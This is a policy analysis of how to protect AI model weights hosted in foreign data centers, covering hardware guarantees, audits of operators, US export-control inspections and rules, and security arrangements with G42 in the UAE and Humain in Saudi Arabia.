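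*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this kind of protection around the AI chip itself. A sealed enclosure would contain the chip, its memory and a second, smaller processor that all data would have to pass through. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe its secret keys. It could also be set to destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

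The second processor, which Petrie and colleagues call a guarantee processor, could enforce rules about what the chip does. One rule might encrypt the weights whenever they leave the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. Another might let the model run only with its safeguards in place. Either the chip's owner or a group of governments acting jointly could set the rules. The researchers want the whole design to be open source so that rival states could all inspect it.

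The proposal includes giving another state irrevocable, private access to a model while preventing that state from copying it, altering it or removing its safeguards, a combination that no current arrangement offers. This could ease the conflict between an American developer and a Polish customer over who can shut the model off.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices might have to install a firmware update every three months or so, or stop working. Whoever issues the updates could then shut down the Polish site by withholding one. Poland would need a say in issuing them, or a guarantee that its existing uses could continue without them. The developer would have good reason to refuse that guarantee, because it would leave known security flaws in place.

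The enclosure is also hard to engineer. A rack of 72 GPUs can use more than 100 kilowatts, so pipes and cables must pass through the barrier without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs would be expensive, because opening the enclosure to replace one faulty part would erase its keys and might destroy the chips.

So far these guarantees exist only as designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the rules they can enforce. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still lists such hardware among the proposals for future agreements. It calls it an open question whether devices outside a chip can always make up for missing security inside it.

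Developers choosing a host can now buy confidential computing, remote attestation and a rough location check, but not an AI server that reliably destroys its secrets when a skilled attacker opens it. Until such servers are available, controlling who can enter the server room in Warsaw is as important as encrypting the weights.

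## Auditing an operator in another country

A signed report from a chip cannot show who entered the server room, so somebody has to visit the site. Under the 2025 hosting standard, a private assessor had to examine the controls every year, and BIS could ask to see a validated end user's records and buildings at any time. BIS never enforced the standard, so nobody knows how well these checks would have worked.

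### The checks in the 2025 standard

Paragraph 14(b) required a third-party assessor (3PAO), a private firm accredited under FedRAMP, to attest every year that the site met the NIST controls. The host had to make the attestation available to BIS. Only firms that had already completed a FedRAMP High certification for a cloud provider could serve as the assessor.

The yearly attestation covered "the above NIST 800-53 requirements", meaning FedRAMP High and the nine extra controls. No outside assessor had to confirm that a host met paragraph 15, which limited how fast weights could leave, or paragraph 18, which contained the standard's own rules on staff vetting. A host could therefore have received a clean attestation every year without an independent test of whether the model could be copied out of the building. A contract should extend the attestation to both paragraphs.

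Paragraph 10 required a VEU to count its advanced chips at each site and report the results every 1 February and 1 August, including chips it had lost, broken, moved or resold. The first part of the paragraph is so badly worded that it could be read as excluding Tier 2 countries, which BIS surely did not intend. Because the count covered only chips, a developer should ask for a similar inventory of every copy of the weights, including backups and fine-tuned versions, and of every key that can decrypt them.

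Paragraph 11 required a VEU to give BIS its records on request, cooperate when BIS audited its records or facilities, and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement. Paragraphs 10 and 11 applied only to VEUs, so an American company that hosted controlled weights in Warsaw without VEU status would have needed the yearly attestation but would not have had to give BIS the chip counts or the access required by paragraph 11.

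### An audit, step by step

NIST's guide to assessing its controls describes three methods: examining documents and systems, interviewing people, and testing. An audit of a 500-server site outside Warsaw might take several weeks and go roughly as follows.

The assessor and the developer first agree on the scope of the audit. A host can make a weak site look secure by keeping the scope narrow, for instance by leaving out the office from which administrators log in. The scope should include everyone who can reach the weights, wherever they work, and every company that guards, cleans or repairs the site.

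The assessor next reviews documents such as network diagrams, staff lists, repair records and last year's alarms. These are most useful when compared with each other. If the staff list shows that an engineer left in March but the door log shows that her badge opened the server hall in May, the assessor has a serious finding before leaving the office.

Interviews show whether staff do what the documents describe. The assessor should talk to technicians and guards without their managers present, include the night shift, and bring an interpreter who does not work for the host. A good question for a guard is what he would do if two police officers arrived at 3 a.m. and asked for a server.

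The assessor then inspects a sample of machines, and should choose them personally from the full list of serial numbers. If the host has neglected 25 of the 500 servers, a random sample of 60 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If a spy has altered a single server, the same sample has only a 12 percent chance of including it. Sampling is therefore much better at finding widespread neglect than targeted sabotage. Remote attestation can check the firmware of every server, which leaves the assessor more time to look for broken seals and added devices.

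Penetration testers can start with a technician's login and try to get a dummy file as large as the real weights out of the building. The assessor records how much of it leaves before anyone stops them. According to MeriTalk, when the Commerce Department's inspector general simulated an attack on BIS's own network, the agency noticed nothing until the testers set off alerts on purpose, and its response then failed to get them out. Reading BIS's security policies would probably not have revealed these failures.

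The final report lists each weakness, how serious it is, and when the host must fix it. The assessor should send it directly to the developer and the host at the same time, so that the host cannot soften a draft. The report could also help someone break in. Because BIS did poorly in its own test, a host would have reason to send the agency a summary and let its officers read the full version on site.

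| Step | What it can establish | What can change the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which buildings, networks and companies the audit covers | The host adds a network link or hires a new contractor |
| Documents | The host has rules, contracts and records that agree with each other | Staff stop following the rules |
| Interviews | The people on duty know what to do | A trained guard leaves |
| Machine sample | The inspected servers had approved software and intact seals | Someone opens a casing or installs a program |
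| Penetration test | These testers did or did not get in by the routes they tried | Someone discovers a new software flaw |
| Chip count | The listed chips were in the building | A truck takes them away |

Findings about the building stay accurate longer than findings about software, staff and their habits, since features such as a windowless server hall will probably be the same next year. But the weights depend mostly on those other protections, which can change within a day.

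### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The 2025 standard did not specify who should choose or pay the assessor. The host would presumably have done both, so an assessor who failed the host in an audit would have risked losing the next year's contract.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. A judgment about security is harder to repeat than a smokestack measurement, but a second audit firm could still retest a random tenth of the controls in Warsaw,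 and the first firm would know in advance that this might happen.

A rule about ownership would only partly secure an assessor's independence. BIS's January 2026 rule on selling chips to China requires an independent laboratory to confirm what the chips can do. According to PolicyRisk, the laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the companies involved. Similar conditions for hosting would exclude an assessor owned by the host's parent company, but an assessor with no shares in the host could still depend on its fees.

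The simplest improvement is for the developer to choose the assessor and set the fee, which the host pays into an account it does not control. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the site and may want it to open on time. That conflict is tolerable when the developer would suffer most of the harm from a theft. For a model like Mythos, where outsiders would suffer much of the harm, a government should choose the assessor.

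Government inspectors can have conflicting interests too. Staff of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports, have carried out checks on foreign buyers of American firearms. GAO found that these staff had no guidance for the checks, so BIS could not be reasonably sure they were qualified or impartial.

Few private assessors can simulate an attack by a leading intelligence service. A firm with FedRAMP High experience knows access lists and software updates well, but it may never have taken apart an AI server or tried to hide stolen data in a chatbot's answers. A developer that needs SL4 should hire specialists for both. US government teams have more of the relevant skills, but the Polish government might not want American intelligence staff practicing break-ins at a building that holds its ministries' data.

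### Permission to enter the site and read its logs

A private assessor can visit a Polish data center because the host has agreed to it in a contract, which can allow visits without notice. An American official who comes to enforce US law needs the Polish government's consent. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), BIS staff notify the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, and schedule it with the US embassy's help. This notice will usually give a host time to hide violations.

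Even a contract is not enough if the party that signed it had no authority to permit the test. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, an American assessment firm, to test the security of several courthouses. Two of its employees broke into one at night, and the local sheriff arrested them. The county owned the building, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorize a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. A tester in Warsaw should carry written permission from both the operator and the landlord.

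Companies other than the operator may guard the site or own the chips. If the assessor has an agreement only with the operator, the guard company can refuse to show its shift records and the chip owner can refuse to let anyone open a server. The developer may be a cloud tenant whose software the operator cannot inspect. The assessor then also has to examine the developer's part of the system, which some developers will dislike.

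A foreign auditor will find it harder to obtain a host's logs than to enter its site. The logs contain personal data, and under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order does not by itself justify sending such data out of the EU unless an international agreement supports it. If BIS had demanded a Polish host's logs under paragraph 11, the host might have had to choose between keeping its VEU status and complying with European law. The logs could also include classified requests from a ministry, which Poland allows only people with the right clearance to read.

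An assessor can avoid part of this problem by reading logs in Warsaw without taking copies, or by running agreed searches that return only totals, such as how many times an administrator opened the weights outside working hours. For classified logs, the assessor would need a Polish colleague with a security clearance.

Financial regulators have some experience with this kind of dispute. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, including foreign firms. It had to negotiate access to European firms country by country, partly because of data protection, and reached agreements with Germany in 2012 and France in 2013. China blocked full inspections for more than a decade and allowed them only in 2022, after the US Congress had passed a law that could remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. Poland would be far more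 cooperative than China, but the European agreements suggest that access takes years to arrange even among allies, so a developer should settle the terms of access before the weights arrive.

### How much BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects foreign buyers mainly through end-use checks. An officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as declared. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or, if the officer could not complete the check, "unverified". In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

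Export control officers posted to US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025. That is about 135 checks per officer a year, or nearly three every working week. An officer on that schedule has time to count servers, but not to spend weeks testing whether somebody could copy the model weights.

The numbers have risen since, though it is unclear by how much. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas. In that testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and asked for enough money to raise the overseas number to 65. In November The Atlantic counted about a dozen of the agency's special agents abroad, out of fewer than 200 in total, though it and Kessler may have counted different jobs.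 RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays The Atlantic's report, adds that three or four agents at a time had been working as bodyguards for the commerce secretary. The department acknowledged the assignments, called them temporary and cited threats against him. Even 65 overseas officials would be fewer than one for each country in which BIS made checks in 2025.

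The quality of the checks is uneven. In its May audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that staff had not filed supporting evidence for 111 of them in the agency's records system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the visit report. The office also counted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus over two years. Officers rated 38 of these unfavorable and could not complete another 94, about one in seven.

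The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a second audit, covered checks in China and Hong Kong. It found in June that 99 of the 642 checks BIS approved over five years were still open in the system, and that officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. The agency agreed to both of the audit's recommendations for closer supervision. Inspecting a site in Poland is easier than inspecting one in Hong Kong, but the results go into the same records system. On 20 November the inspector general opened a new evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

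The State Department runs a comparable program for weapons exports, called Blue Lantern, with checks both before and after shipment. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The program concentrates on suspicious cases, so this share does not apply to arms buyers in general. The result still suggests that well-targeted checks find problems often enough to be worth making.

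For a restricted model, BIS could realistically confirm that the chips are where the host reported them. The developer and its assessor would have to check nearly everything else.

### Customer checks under the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule relies much less on official visits. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, chip suppliers must check on the data centers they supply, and those data centers must know their customers. A supplier needs a license if it knows a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

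TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. A data center can therefore rent 758 H100s to such companies and stay just below the limit.

A host cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips across sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule counts sites as a single system if they share resources, balance work or copy data between them. A company that linked 400 H100s in Warsaw with 400 in Prague in this way and rented them to a Chinese customer would exceed the limit. The rule also covers customers elsewhere who train models for, or provide models to, a company from the embargoed group.

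Suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data center's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier can overcome the presumption only by resolving the doubt before shipping. This gets information from abroad without an inspector or a foreign government's consent, because a data center that stays silent has trouble buying chips.

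According to National Law Review, a data center that starts providing this much computing power to such a company needs authorization from BIS, even if it has had the chips for years. Data centers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not explain what happens to those whose applications are still pending at the deadline. WilmerHale raises doubts about the rule's legal basis because BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed the legislation.

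All of this concerns who uses the chips and has almost nothing to do with how the host protects model weights. A site in Warsaw that serves only Polish ministries would satisfy the rule even if it kept the weights unencrypted on a server that every employee could open. The license threshold doesn't indicate the danger either, because 32 H100s, less than a twentieth of the number that requires a license, have enough memory for the entire 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples.

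Katten advises data centers to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their customer contracts. A developer can usefully write the same rights into its contract with a host, along with a presumption that the host has failed an audit if it withholds records or turns an assessor away.

### Penalties

Under paragraph 19 of the 2025 standard, BIS could have revoked a company's VEU status in one country or worldwide, refused it chips or export licenses, and imposed other penalties under US law. For a large American cloud company, losing the status worldwide would have cost far more than a single Polish site could earn. Because that penalty is so severe, BIS would have been unlikely to impose it on a major company for a lapse such as missed guard patrols.

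The standard also discouraged honest reporting, because a VEU had to report its own failures to BIS, which could then revoke its status for them. A contract works better with graduated responses, such as a deadline for fixing minor faults, a halt to new model versions for repeated ones, and termination only for serious breaches. The response should also be more lenient if the host reports the fault promptly.

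BIS has become much tougher on ordinary export violations. Its civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, for exports to a blacklisted company. Fines like these threaten an American operator far more than a Polish one, though a Polish company would still have a reason to comply because it needs American chips.

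Penalties also come late. According to the inspector general's May audit, BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. It had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened during the period under review. By the time a case closes, someone who stole a model's weights could have used them for years. A developer that controls the decryption keys can act much faster.

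Host countries can face consequences as well. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will look for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. This gives a government a reason to monitor who uses its data centers, but no reason to check the data centers' security.

### Keeping watch between audits

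Even frequent surprise visits can miss a lapse in security, and a thief may need the guards to be absent for only one night. If a host lets its guard patrols lapse for 30 days, four surprise visits a year on random dates have about a 29 percent chance of catching the lapse while it lasts, and twelve have about a 64 percent chance.

One remedy is to station an inspector permanently at the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it rotates inspectors after some years so they do not grow too close to the staff. BIS has far too few people to do the same for data centers. A bill summarized by Congress.wiki (2025) would post at least 20 export control officers to embassies and consulates, but each would still have to cover a whole country or more.

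The developer could instead post its own engineers to Warsaw, which requires only the host's agreement and Polish work permits. The engineers would notice a door that someone keeps propping open, and they could inspect servers after unexplained restarts. Two or three people could cover ordinary working hours. But they would become obvious targets for bribery, so they should not hold the keys.

A joint team with the host state could include Polish inspectors with the legal power to demand documents and the clearance to read classified logs. The arrangement is practical, since the American accounting regulator often inspects European firms together with their national regulators. But a joint inspection would also show the Polish state, a possible attacker, where the site is weak. A sensible division would have Polish inspectors examine the building, the guards and the classified logs, while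 only the developer's team examines the keys and the interfaces to the weights.

Allied countries could also recognize each other's auditors. A Polish assessor costs less to send to Warsaw than a foreign one, speaks the language and may already have clearance. The closest precedent is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 countries, including the United States, accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls. For most products, they automatically accept only certificates based on fairly light testing. Governments that want deeper assurance tend to rely on laboratories they know. Mutual recognition for data centers would probably follow the same pattern, so it could cover guards, fire doors and staff records but is unlikely to cover defenses against an intelligence service.

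Continuous reporting is the cheapest remedy and the only one that covers every hour. The site can send the developer a continuous record of door openings, administrator logins, software changes and outgoing data rates. But the host controls the equipment that produces these reports, and can feed a sensor false data if it wants to deceive the developer. The developer's engineers can test for this by staging small incidents. They might open a server casing at an unannounced hour, then check whether the alarm reaches California with the correct timestamp.

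For the general-purpose model in the Warsaw example, resident engineers and continuous reporting should provide most of the oversight. A firm chosen by the developer should also audit the operator every year, and a cleared Polish inspector should check the classified logs. Additional visits by BIS would do little to protect the weights unless the agency starts sending people with the time and training to look for more than missing chips.

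## Agreements with host governments: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

A hosting company cannot keep its security commitments if its own government orders it to break them. Suppose G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, agrees in a contract with an American developer that no outsider will touch the servers holding the model. If an Emirati security agency then demands the servers, G42's managers must either hand them over and face a lawsuit in the United States or refuse and face prosecution at home, and most managers would choose the lawsuit. Only the host government can remove this conflict, by promising not to make such demands.

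### What a state can promise

For a site in Abu Dhabi, a developer would want at least these promises from the Emirati government:

| Promise | What it means in practice | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No seizure | Police investigating a customer take that customer's logs and leave the servers | Someone copies the weights and leaves the servers in place |
| No compelled access | No agency orders an engineer to hand over a key or let a specialist in | An agency gives the order in secret |
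| Consent to inspection | US officials and the developer's assessor may enter at short notice and open machines | Officials warn the host before the visit |
| Enforcement against diversion | Prosecutors charge a reseller who ships chips to China | Prosecutors avoid companies with powerful owners |

If guards turn an inspector away, the developer knows immediately that the state has broken the agreement, but it may never find out if the state secretly gives an order to an engineer. The developer should therefore keep the decryption keys outside the UAE, regardless of the agreement's terms.

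A treaty with the host government usually binds its judges and future ministers, but a letter from a minister may not. Estonia, for example, keeps backup copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data center, and a 2017 treaty bars the Luxembourg authorities from entering that space without Estonia's permission. An American developer could not sign such a treaty, so the US government would have to, and it would then decide whether a breach justified a dispute with an ally.

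AAP's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable* describes a related idea that G42 markets to governments, in which two states agree in advance whose law governs data and systems that one hosts for the other. The same kind of clause could cover a developer's model weights.

The UAE has made comparable commitments before. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* cites Abu Dhabi airport, where US customs officers carry out inspections and enforce US law, and the 2009 agreement on civilian nuclear energy. The nuclear agreement is the better model because its text is public. The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium, and the United States can demand its material and equipment back if the UAE breaks the terms. That right would do almost nothing to protect model weights, since the UAE could return the drives and keep a copy.

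### G42, China and Microsoft

G42 is unusually close to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). He can presumably keep other agencies from interfering with G42's sites. But a developer worried about the Emirati security services would be relying on a company chaired by one of the country's top security officials, and a prosecutor looking into chip smuggling at G42 would be investigating that official's company.

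The main objection to G42 in Washington was its business with China. The company sold its stakes in Chinese firms in November 2023 and cut other ties with them, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024). Republican congressman Mike Gallagher still called for an investigation two months later. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The US government also approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 that year.

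The Microsoft deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The UAE Embassy describes the agreement's standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI as binding. It also says the agreement was developed "in close consultation with both governments", which is weaker than saying that both signed it. If the agreement binds only the companies, it leaves the original problem unsolved.

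G42's security work began partly because the UAE worried, after the CLOUD Act of 2018, that US courts could obtain Emirati data from American cloud companies. G42 built software on top of Microsoft's confidential computing so that Microsoft could give a court only encrypted files. An American developer worried about Emirati courts would want similar protection, with G42 holding model weights it cannot read.

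Semafor also reported what G42 had done at its sites, citing people familiar with them:

- G42 equipped new data centers only with hardware from Western countries, and stripped parts linked to China from older ones, even parts that were unplugged.
- It separated the computing systems physically from the cameras and cooling, so that an intruder could not use a hacked camera to reach the servers.
- It screened customers, workers and visitors, and did not let Chinese nationals work at the data centers.
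- It monitored activity in real time, partly to notice customers who might be training dangerously large models.
- It hired US Defense Department contractors to look for ways in.

These measures are serious, and the separation from building systems goes further than at many commercial sites. FIPS 140-2, which the article calls "military-level" encryption, is an ordinary US government standard for encryption products and has been replaced by a newer version. Most of the measures are meant to keep China out. The reports do not explain who holds the encryption keys, how fast data can leave, or what G42 would do if the Emirati government asked for access.

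### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its current compliance program the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). According to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025), the RTE has approval under BIS guidelines. The UAE's ambassador in Washington promised regular audits, outside validation and active oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

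It is hard to tell how strict the RTE is. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* reports that the RTE's controls align with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which FedRAMP High takes its 410 controls. A site could follow those principles with many fewer controls. Neither government appears to have published a list of the RTE's controls or the result of an audit.

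In February 2026, G42 announced an addition to the program, which it says is designed to verify where regulated hardware is and who physically controls it, and to show continuously how customers use it. The UAE Embassy calls this a "common operating picture" and says that cryptography tracks every token and workload on the cluster. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg also stressed that the addition was voluntary, so G42 could presumably stop it.

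Accounts of its progress conflict. In November 2025, Khaleej Times reported that the chip licenses built on a common operating picture the two countries had already developed. Four months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" one, but described the RTE as already operational. The embassy calls it a pilot. In 2025, "common operating picture" may have meant only a shared understanding, but a developer should ask for a demonstration before relying on the system.

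Even a finished version would mainly show who was using the chips. An approved customer with an approved workload could still smuggle out pieces of the model, so the site would need the output checks described earlier. Close tracking may also deter some of G42's customers, who buy its services partly to keep their data away from the US government.

### The May 2025 framework and the first chips

President Trump and the UAE's president announced a broader partnership in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It centers on a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus, starting with 1 gigawatt. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the partnership has "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of US technology".

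The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to "joint commitments" and "robust US security standards" without specifying either, and gives the two governments 30 days to set up a working group. The White House said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Sources told Reuters that the country might be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

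In October 2025, after the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States, the US government approved the first licenses under the partnership. They covered chips only for American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, and excluded G42. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company's security was built to "meet and exceed license conditions". Semafor noted that G42 had few upgrades left to offer because its protocols already met industry standards.

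A month later, the US Commerce Department approved G42 after all. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip. For G42, that was 7 percent of the yearly figure reported in May for the whole UAE. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor them. The statement did not list the requirements and said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, so some details may still have been undecided at the time.

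No public evidence suggests that G42's sites became much more secure between October and November. Diplomacy and investment probably explain the change better than new security measures do. The first Nvidia chips reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS let organizations in the UAE that were on a new list receive advanced chips without a license. It kept the license requirement for advanced chips going to anyone else. The Federal Register text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, also moved the country into a group of close export control partners.

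| Organization | Treatment of advanced chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | None |
| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | No license | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | None |
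| Other companies in the UAE | License needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | None |

The rule sets no technical security standard, has no requirements for guards, encryption, staff vetting or audits, and does not mention model weights. A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The government then weighs US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". The 2025 hosting standard also covered a company's track record, but it added 18 more paragraphs of conditions.

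The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on a request, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. An audit like the one described in the previous section would take most of that time, so the government would have to rely largely on evidence the applicant already had or on what intelligence agencies knew about the company.

BIS explained the rule by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its own export controls. BIS also has an export control officer in the country. These are reasonable grounds for trusting a government, but they are little evidence that a particular server room is secure. The July rule also lets the Emirati armed forces receive the chips, whereas the 2025 standard, read literally, would have disqualified a company for doing research with its own country's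 army.

It is unclear whether the "rigorous" requirements of November 2025 still apply. They were conditions of an approval to export chips, and the July rule lets G42 receive chips without a license and does not mention them. They may remain in an unpublished agreement. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) expects the compliance programs that Emirati companies built for earlier approvals to influence what the US government asks of others. G42 also has a practical reason to maintain its program, because it may soon have to apply again.

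Listed companies must still follow the general rules on forbidden users and uses, which since November have included the limit on computing power for Chinese companies. The November rule kept the license requirement for the UAE and the exception for approved organizations, according to Holland & Knight. It also gave that exception a firmer legal basis. Mondaq noted that, for the most powerful chips, the July exception had rested mainly on BIS's explanation of how it would enforce the rules, because the amended license requirement covered only less powerful chips.

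### What "become US companies" could mean

BIS wrote in its explanation of the July rule that G42 and Core42 would have to apply for continued approval if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The regulation itself contains only the expiry date, which applies unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would be wise to get written notice even if it moved its headquarters to the United States.

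BIS has not defined the phrase. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. EnterpriseAM considers several possibilities, which would have very different effects on security.

G42 might register a company in an American state, which would be cheap but would change almost nothing in Abu Dhabi. It might instead sell a majority stake to an American company, which Bloomberg reported it had explored. US authorities could then punish the parent company, the main benefit of the 2025 headquarters rule, but the Emirati police could still enter the building. Or G42 might put its most sensitive operations in a separate unit under American control with its own board. This is the most useful option for a model developer, provided that the unit employs the people who run the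 servers.

American ownership would hurt G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments use its computers while keeping legal control over their data. If G42 were American-owned, the CLOUD Act would apply to G42 itself. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that the change in ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer.

Washington may never insist on the deadline. EnterpriseAM suggests that it could be a checkpoint in case chips reach China, leverage in wider economic talks, or a step toward the US government taking a stake in G42. The UAE can also push back. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and the UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Those investments give the UAE a reason to protect American models, but they also make it harder for Washington to punish the UAE over something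 like a missed audit.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the crown prince chairs the company, so host and state overlap at least as much as they do at G42. Humain got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, and the conditions were described in the same brief terms. In October 2025, an analyst quoted by Semafor thought the Saudi deals were stalling even more than the Emirati ones.

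There is some evidence that Saudi Arabia had to give Washington government-to-government assurances to buy advanced chips. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, attributes this to a US government document but does not say what the assurances were. Far less is public about Humain's sites than about G42's.

BIS does not appear to have published a Saudi version of the July rule, although Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template for other Gulf countries. Humain therefore still needs licenses. Its formal obligations may be stricter than G42's, because BIS can attach conditions to each license, while the July rule attached no security conditions to G42's access.

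### The March 2026 draft

The Saudi assurances came to light through a draft rule that would have made such promises a normal part of large chip sales worldwide. Reuters described these terms in March 2026:

| Size of the installation | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible license, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them joining a larger cluster |
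| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US data centers or security guarantees |

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the tiers slightly differently from Reuters, with inspections for medium-sized installations and state assurances only for the largest. A company like Humain would have needed a promise from the Saudi government to order 35,000 chips under the tiers Reuters describes, but might only have needed to consent to inspections under those in Tom's Hardware.

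The draft would also have applied to allies. A cloud company in Warsaw with 20,000 chips, for example, might have needed the Polish government to vouch for it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official quoted by Reuters, thought the rule could help prevent smuggling but feared that Washington would use such broad license requirements as leverage over allies.

The investment terms worried chip buyers most. Licenses for the UAE had required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The same requirement in other countries could have roughly doubled the cost of a project. Such investments give the US government assets to freeze if the UAE breaks its promises, but they don't protect servers in the UAE.

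The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, which was meant to replace the January 2025 framework, on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it out for review. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) explained that approvals would have depended partly on agreements between governments. The draft would therefore have left much to negotiation even if BIS had adopted it.

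In July the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the 2025 framework and would concentrate on other rules. The November rule did not revive the draft's tiers of state assurances.

### Private terms or a public standard

Negotiation got results in the UAE that a published list of controls might not have. G42 gave up its Chinese investments and removed Chinese equipment because Washington had something it badly wanted. Negotiators can also ask a government for a promise about its own police, which no company could give. They can adapt the terms to each country, for example by demanding protection against missiles in the Gulf, where Iranian drones hit data centers in March 2026.

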